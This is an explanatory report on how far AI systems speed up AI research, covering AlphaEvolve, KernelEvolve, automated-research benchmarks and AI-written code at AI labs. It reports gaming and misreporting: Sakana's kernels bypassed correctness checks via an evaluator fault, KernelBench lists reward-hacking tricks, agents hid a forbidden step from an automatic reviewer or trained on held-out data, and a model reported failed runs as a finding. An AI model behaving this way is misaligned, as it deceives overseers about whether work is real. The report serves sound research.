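A kernel that is 23% faster does 1.23 times as much work per second, so s is 1.23 and the kernel's own time falls by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.23, or about 18.7%. If this saved 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or about 5.3%, of the training time. The most that any improvement to this kernel could save is therefore 5.3% of the original run:

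| Speed of the kernel compared with the original | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Infinitely fast | 5.3% |

AlphaEvolve has already taken one of these 5.3 percentage points, which leaves 4.3 for any later system, however capable.

"23% faster" can also mean that a task takes 23% less time, in which case the kernel took 1 ÷ 23, or about 4.3%, of the run. Rounding adds more uncertainty. If "1%" stands for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, the first method gives a share between 2.7% and 8%. The 23% is also an average over many matrix shapes, and Gemini's training may use some of them much more than others. On any of these assumptions, the kernel was a small part of the run.

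A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. Engineers would need about 69 such savings to halve the run (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), and most of them would have to come from other parts of the program.

The saving in labour was proportionally much larger. Automated experiments did in days what had taken engineers several months, according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks, according to Google DeepMind's announcement. Kernels need retuning for new chips, so this saving can recur. But Amdahl's law applies here too, because kernel tuning is only one of many jobs that have to be finished before a new model is ready.

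### Savings elsewhere in Google's computers

An early version of AlphaEvolve worked on Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still idle, and then no further job fits and the idle processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + c ÷ m + m ÷ c)

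Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would use half of each scores −3. One that would use 90% of the processors and 10% of the memory scores about −10.1, although the shares have the same total. Borg therefore favours machines on which the job would use similar shares of both resources.

Google developed the formula in a simulator with records of past workloads, tested it on newer ones and then deployed it everywhere. Measurements afterwards showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google's engineers preferred it to a rival solution from deep reinforcement learning partly because they could read and debug it. The formula may well save more computing than the kernel, but the saving is spread over everything Google runs. Since the formula balances processors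 and memory, its benefit to training on AI chips is probably indirect.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for FlashAttention, an efficient way to compute attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another. The kernel became 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement), and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The kernel was for a model in use on GPUs, the more common kind of AI chip, so the change sped up inference (running a finished model), not training. Reinforcement learning and AlphaEvolve both need a lot of inference, so such gains could still help AI development, but Novikov and colleagues give no figure for this.

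The hardware result is the weakest of the four. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the software that turns such a design into a physical layout independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it at an earlier stage.

### When the evaluator is wrong

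Three months before AlphaEvolve, the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, the programming framework for Nvidia's chips. Sakana advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that several had bypassed the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code. Sakana apologised, repaired the evaluator and promised to revise its paper, in a statement included in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

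The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel problems from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. The lab's later *KernelBench v0.1* catalogues the common tricks. Some models write a kernel and never call it. Others submit a kernel that does nothing, which can pass if the test reads the kernel's output from memory that still contains the correct answer.

In a later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana's Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with exploitable faults, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the fake kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. Some of the faults were outside the correctness checks. The evaluation group METR had found problems with about 40 of the tasks, and in some of them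 the PyTorch code used as the baseline was needlessly slow. Lange and colleagues responded by building a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions. Their system still reached speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on its tasks, so part of the ability was real.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats reward hacking as a central failure of the approach and notes that real performance can even get worse. It analyses thousands of runs by agents built on three frontier models.

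AlphaEvolve's results at Google are less open to this doubt, mostly because engineers restricted what it could change. A tiling heuristic affects a kernel's speed but not its answers. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that Borg has already judged able to run the job. The FlashAttention code could have contained errors, so the team compared its output with the original's on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. These precautions make the gains more credible, but they rely on human work that would be absent from a closed loop.

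### Davis's doubts and the choice of baseline

In an early outside assessment, *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis found the gains in Google's infrastructure impressive but could not evaluate them, partly for lack of expertise and partly because Google DeepMind had published too little. Davis wanted to know how many hours people had spent, how many settings they had tried, how much computing power the searches had used, and what had happened on the problems where AlphaEvolve set no record. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* has since supplied a little of this information by describing the experts' months of work. But without knowing how much labor and computing power the kernel project took, one can't calculate its net saving.

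Davis was more sceptical about the result that got the most attention, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The new method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications. For matrices of ordinary numbers, it would therefore need somewhere between 50 and 144 multiplications. The baseline is also open to objection, because methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Novikov and colleagues reply in a footnote that those methods, unlike Strassen's, cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices.

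The kernel still performs the same multiplication as before, and AlphaEvolve only changed how it divides up the work. The baseline was a heuristic that experts had designed and Google was using, which is a much better standard than unoptimised PyTorch code. However, AlphaEvolve's result was not compared with the best tile size that a full search could find for each shape, so the 23% speedup may partly reflect how much room the old heuristic left for improvement. That affects how much skill one credits to AlphaEvolve, but Gemini's training run became 1% shorter either way.

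### KernelEvolve and later deployments

Meta built a similar system, KernelEvolve, for the models that choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These models run on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on Meta's own MTIA chips, and each combination of chip and operation may need its own kernel. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta's engineers, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks for each kernel.

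An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal. A language model then writes candidate kernels, which the system arranges in a tree. From any point in the tree, the system can refine a promising kernel, combine ideas from several, or start over. Each candidate's score is the running time of the compiled PyTorch version divided by the candidate's running time, or zero if the candidate fails to run or gives wrong results. Public training data contains no code for Meta's chips, so the system retrieves passages from the hardware manuals and adds them to the prompt.

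Single kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as their PyTorch baselines. The effect on whole models was smaller, as Amdahl's law predicts. Meta's engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that one advertising model could handle over 60% more requests in the same time on Nvidia chips, and that another trained over 25% faster on MTIA chips. The Nvidia baseline already used PyTorch's optimising compiler and Nvidia's own libraries, so a weak baseline probably doesn't explain that gain.

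Both gains are far above Gemini's 1%. Training 25% faster takes 20% less time, so if faster kernels account for all the gain, those kernels must have used at least a fifth of the original time. Google's tiling kernel used about a twentieth of Gemini's. Meta's models also depend on many unusual operations that standard libraries don't cover, and nobody had found the time to tune them all by hand.

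For some operations, the main benefit is having a kernel at all. Without one for the AI chip, Meta may have to run that part of the model on separate machines with ordinary processors. In one case, this raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 milliseconds to at least 97.

Google has extended AlphaEvolve to more of its systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published that May, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a cache, a store of recently used data, while earlier efforts had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for a given amount of data users ask it to store. The report has no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud was still quoting the original 23% and 1% in December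 2025.

Anyone has been able to use AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud since July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes what early customers did with it. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. Klarna's search could redesign the model's architecture, whereas Google's could change only the tiling of a single kernel, and experts had probably tuned Klarna's code less beforehand. Users still write the starting program and the evaluator, and a director at the software company JetBrains said that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

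### Whether a faster Gemini finds more savings

AlphaEvolve improved the code that trains Gemini, increased the supply of computing power and made kernel engineers more productive, but it did not choose which of these to work on. Once engineers had set up a problem, the inner loop of editing and scoring ran by itself in days, with a timer or simulator verifying the results. The outer loop, in which one Gemini improves the training of the next, still needed people at the start and the end. Novikov and colleagues call its gains "moderate" and estimate that each round takes months.

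Gemini did improve Gemini's training, but recursive self-improvement also requires that the next Gemini be better at finding such improvements. This requirement is partly met, because a better Gemini should make AlphaEvolve better. AlphaEvolve does better with stronger language models, and it did worse when Novikov and colleagues left it with only a small one. Its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, gained nothing from larger models.

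The argument is weak where it moves from a 1% saving in training time to a better Gemini. Google can finish the same model slightly sooner, which makes it no better at writing kernels, or train the model for about 1% longer. Developers usually multiply the computing power several times over to get a clearly stronger model, so an extra 1% would hardly be noticeable. Gemini has improved a great deal since 2025, and AlphaEvolve with it, but almost none of that can be due to this kernel. The next version will also have less left to improve in the same code. Whether many small savings across a whole laboratory could compound is a separate question.

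The saving also extends beyond language models, since a faster matrix multiplication helps any neural network that uses the same kernel on the same chips, possibly including the successor that Byrnes expects. Byrnes allows language models a similar role when he compares them to PyTorch. Someone who holds the detour view can accept every result in this case without changing their forecast.

The loop would be stronger if the next base models were trained on what AlphaEvolve achieves. Novikov and colleagues suggest doing this, and think it would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. Meta already does something like this on a smaller scale. The models that write its kernels include Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own language models. Making an advertising model run faster doesn't make these models better at writing kernels, but Meta also uses records of what worked in each search to train smaller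 models, with measured kernel speed as the reward. According to Meta, the improved models find better kernels in fewer steps, and their searches then provide better training data.

Meta calls this a "compounding flywheel" but gives no figures for successive rounds. It says it wants compact models that match the kernel-writing ability of much larger ones at a lower cost. That would be useful to Meta but, like DeepSeek's distillation, would not produce a stronger teacher.

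## Agents that improve training runs and choose experiments

AlphaEvolve searched for better versions of programs that engineers had already chosen. Much of AI research is more open-ended, because a researcher has to decide what to try next, run the experiment and work out whether the result means anything. Several groups have tested language models on this work, usually as agents, which act by themselves over many steps. The best models do better than skilled people in tests where a program scores every attempt within minutes, but models mostly do worse in tests where an expert has to judge their ideas.

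### Speeding up a small training run

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

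The multiple is a ratio:

speed-up = running time of the starting code ÷ running time of the final code

If the starting code takes 52 minutes and the final program takes one, the speed-up is 52. If the starting code were more carelessly written and took 104 minutes, the same final program would count as a speed-up of 104. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not measure real training speed. Engineers have already spent years on the code for a frontier run, which also has to keep thousands of chips busy at once. AlphaEvolve worked on code of that kind and made a kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

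Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model starts from the same code. Mythos Preview's program ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. The comparison with people shows only that Claude gets much further than a person does in a working day, not how far a person would get in a month.

Public contests show the same dependence on the starting point. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. They started in 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes, and by the end of 2025 they had cut that to under three. By contrast, in autoresearch (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy started an agent on code he had already tuned by hand. The agent changes the code, trains for a few minutes and keeps the change if the loss falls. In two days it found about 20 useful changes, which together cut a training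 run by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

PostTrainBench tests agents on the later stages of training. An agent gets a small pretrained model, one H100 and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. In results from March 2026, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23%, while the developers' own tuned versions averaged 51%. But on a test of calling software tools, one agent's model beat the developers' version. Those agents are now several generations old.

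METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot study of how much a newer model helps people who use AI for this kind of work. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot had only one task and no group working without AI. Still, time saved is a closer measure of researcher uplift than how much faster the code runs, and 1.8 is far smaller than the 52-fold speedup in code.

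### METR's longer tasks

METR also combines results on many tasks into one measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

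The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some of these times come from only a few attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

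A more serious doubt is whether tasks with checkable answers resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the lengths of the tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which derives the horizons from models' scores on a different index. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

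METR has added some tasks that no program can score. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, models are improving. METR rated the evaluation designs of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

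### Agents that run a whole project

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress is measured by how much of the gap is closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and built the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

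Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and code, and worked for up to 48 hours. Their methods could not use test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

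Three to five tests measured each fault. For each test the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The researchers then took the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies the numbers together before taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on each of three tests scores 0.5, while one that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores 0. The agents therefore had to find methods that improved the model's behaviour on every test. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly lowered the model's general abilities, so the agents could not make the model safer by making it less capable.

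On all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model on another test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

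People had the harder job because, unlike the agents, they could not see a score and revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so a promising idea that scores zero on one component scores zero overall. The agents could find and fix such a weakness. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The unseen tests limit this problem, and Chen and colleagues do not present the result as a direct contest. They propose that people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

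Another experiment is relevant to whether researchers still need to choose the direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let agents in another 30 choose their own direction, and found that the human ideas did not help.

Monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. The agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, imitated the test in their training data, or hid a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer.

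### Choosing the next step

Ruthenis suspects that when a language model seems to think well, the user is supplying the judgement. Anthropic ran a test that bears on this. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher was about to pursue an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various Claude models the session up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

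Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, the margin of error on each figure is about eight percentage points. Anthropic had selected moments at which the person went wrong, so Opus 4.5's idea was no better than the person's mistake about half the time, and its 51% does not show that it matched a researcher.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the person had made a strong move, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. The two results can be combined. If a fraction p of a researcher's decisions were of the poor kind, Mythos Preview would win

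0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all comparisons. This passes one half only when p is above 0.68, so the model would be the better guide overall only for someone who goes wrong more than two times in three. A researcher who asks for a second opinion when stuck could benefit much sooner than that. The judge is a weak point in both versions, because it is a Claude model as well and nobody ran the steps it preferred.

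### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids that weakness by running the experiments. It divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and leaves out the first. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research tasks, including selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning a model and protecting one against hostile prompts, and they keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them.

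Two agents split the work so that taste can be judged separately from programming skill. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment. This cycle repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours of the chip's time or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, did the Researcher's job with the same Coder and limits. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

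The main measure is how much computing each side needs for the same result:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would typically match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its score on the other seven is about the same (2.25). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The comparison favors the human experts, because it sets the model's average over six runs against the best human attempt.

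The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results vary greatly between tasks. An average can hide this variation. For example, a model that needs a tenth of the expert's computing on one task and twice as much on another has multipliers of 10 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is about 2.2.

Jaffe and Sherburn find that the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since. The quality of the final result, ignoring how quickly a model reached it, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. These findings are compatible because scores in research tasks tend to rise steeply at first and then flatten. On a flat stretch, a slightly better researcher passes the expert's final score many hours earlier. Models are getting much faster at reaching expert results, but their lead over experts in the final result is growing slowly.

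The experts remained better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

More thinking between experiments may help. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished, it began to predict results and list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53%, although the interval is wide enough that there may have been no gain. If the effect is real, a laboratory short of chips for experiments could partly compensate by letting its models think for longer.

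### Judging ideas that nobody has tried

A Researcher in TasteVal soon finds out whether an idea worked, but someone deciding which project to fund, or which of two proposals to pursue for six months, has to judge without that feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of decision in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. A model then had to pick the better proposal in each pair.

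The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), nine more than guessing would give. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the results are too imprecise to show which model judges best.

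Baig and colleagues put human agreement at 77%. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from researchers other than the two who had set the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs of proposals allowed that check. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The test therefore covers the minority of cases in which people largely agree. Even there, it measures agreement with experts, who can all be wrong, so a model with better judgment would lose points when it correctly disagreed with them.

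*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, then compared these with papers that appeared in 2026. The models found the topics that researchers took up, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who did not know where each proposal came from rated the models' work closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. This is some evidence against the hope that models have good ideas that people overlook, though the experts were again predicting success rather than observing it.

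The research group Epoch AI took tasks from its own daily work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded models by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra made one error that experienced researchers watch for. In a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

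Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the standard on any task. This result slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence on InnovationEval, another Epoch test, that AI cannot yet do so.

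### Does the score make the difference?

Put side by side, the results seem to follow a simple rule, that models do best where they can see a score.

| Test | Does the model see a score as it works? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training code | Yes, within minutes | 52 times as fast; a person reaches 4 times in 4–8 hours |
| Automated alignment researchers | Yes, after each attempt | Better than the best human idea on 7 of 7 faults |
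| TasteVal | Yes, after each experiment | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt |
| Anthropic's next steps | No | Wins 64% against poor human moves; models win about 20% against strong ones |
| TASTE | No | 60% agreement with experts, against 77% for people |
| Epoch's own work | No | No model meets the staff standard |

Epoch AI found a similar division when it looked for acceleration in AI progress in general. Three measures showed acceleration, and they are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. One possible explanation of the rule is that developers train models most on tasks they can score. But a model may also do better on scored tasks because it can correct itself along the way, even if its judgement is no better there. The tests in the table cannot distinguish between these explanations because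 they differ in many other ways, including how long people had and how they took part.

TasteVal comes closer, because Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that removed only the score. The model was told that its final submission would be scored, but not how, and it saw no results while working. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.12 with the score and 0.54 without it. The older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had the score while they worked, so the models' figures without it are lower bounds on how they would compare with experts who had no score either.

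If the halving is real, a visible score matters, but less than the gap between the two halves of the table suggests. The multiplier has lately doubled every three months, so a halving amounts to about three months of progress. The newer model also led the older one by about as much without the score (9.5 times) as with it (8 times), which suggests that models working without a score lag behind but improve at a similar rate. In almost every run without a score, the models built their own test. Opus 5.0 often assembled its test from public data that resembled what it expected the examiners to use. Opus 4.5 mostly held back some of its own training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the final result poorly. Building a good measure of progress is a substantial part of research, and the newer model was better at it.

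TasteVal also casts some doubt on the rule for another reason. Choosing the next experiment takes judgement, which people who expected language models to remain tools usually reserved for humans. Opus 5.5 chose more efficiently than the experts did. Its task and the training-code test both gave quick feedback. Scoring usually took under ten minutes, and a bad choice wasted a few hours on one chip. A laboratory that tries a new idea at full scale may wait weeks for a result and have the money for only one attempt. The models' record is worst on decisions like this, which have to be made before any results come in, and TasteVal does not test them.

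### What the gain is worth to the next model

These agents improve two inputs to AI development, the labour of running experiments and the use of research compute. Chen and colleagues' agents also improved training methods. A multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to a chip that runs experiments 2.3 times as fast. It does not speed up the final training run, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that running the same experiments in sequence more quickly is different from running more of them at once. If such experiments take up half the time needed to develop a model, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.3, or about 72% of what it was. Nobody has measured the true share, and the tests cannot measure it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead estimates how fast the company's models improve.

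People set the goal in every case. They chose the training code, the faults and the research tasks, and wrote the scoring. After that, the agents needed little direction, and the human ideas that Chen and colleagues supplied added nothing. The work was divided more sharply between people and agents than it was with AlphaEvolve, where people still narrowed each problem down to a single block of code.

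Most of the checking relied on timers and hidden tests, with monitors as a further layer. In TasteVal, an automatic auditor looked for forbidden shortcuts, and people confirmed what it flagged. It found no shortcuts in the newest models' official submissions, partly because the designers had built the tasks to prevent them. Among the rest, the most common violation was training on the data meant for checking progress. On Epoch's tasks, experts had to read everything to catch errors such as GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment.

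The trend of each model helping the next one more is clearer here than in the earlier cases. Newer models choose experiments better, and by a growing factor. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. This raised the probability that improvements in taste alone could sustain ever faster progress from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that a trend from single-chip tasks holds for research at the frontier.

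A loop also requires that the experiments lead to better models. A small study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to demonstrating this. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 designed the alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the ten faults. Published recipes for open models use a hundred to a thousand times as much data for alignment training, though Chen and colleagues worked on and measured only those ten faults. The training also targeted the model's conduct, not its skill in research.

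The experiments in TasteVal were also modest. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 submissions with the published literature. Most of the weaker ones tuned a known recipe, most of the better ones combined known parts, and a few altered a known part. None contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Byrnes would expect this, since he thinks the successor paradigm needs an algorithm that nobody has written down. But the experts' submissions contained no new component either, so a 40-hour task may be too short to show whether a language model can invent one.

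## Code that models write inside the companies that train them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now get most of their new code from language models, and they use some of it to train the next models. Because this is ordinary work, nobody does it both with and without AI to measure the difference. The companies mostly publish the amount of code. At Anthropic, the average contributor produces 8 times as much code as before, which probably makes a researcher two to three times as productive, though the figure could be below two.

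### What Anthropic counts

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to the shared code it runs, in May. The share had been in the low single digits until February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. The amount of code each person merged was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and in the second quarter of 2026 it reached 8 times the earlier level.

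The 80% covers only lines of production code that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Ducellier (2026) also gives 90% in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, an article about the documents Anthropic filed before going public.

If a contributor who used to merge 100 lines of code a day now merges 800, and Claude wrote more than 640 of them, that leaves up to 160 lines, which is more than the person merged before. People are probably not typing more code than they used to. Anthropic says that its records omit some of Claude's work and that the remaining lines include code generated automatically by other programs. Claude therefore accounts for nearly all of the growth.

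The figure of 8 is an average over everyone who contributed code in the preceding twelve months, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

People at Anthropic still set the goals but no longer need to specify the method. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, though another Claude judged whether each session succeeded.

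A separate Claude reads each proposed change and looks for bugs and security flaws before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. People also review the code, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same thing at other companies, using records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' output of software did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

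### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the programming model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The tasks it lists are fairly ordinary. Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, propose fixes, and build tools that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from that of older ones. Engineers used it to find faults in the software around the model and to adjust the number of chips as traffic rose and fell during the launch. OpenAI lists no new architecture or training method among these tasks, and does not estimate how much longer the work would have taken without the model.

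OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The typical researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the count began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown greatly over that period, which would have raised the number anyway.

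OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also doing much more technical support and monitoring of training runs, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work. People set the priorities, decide which results to pursue, and intervene during tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

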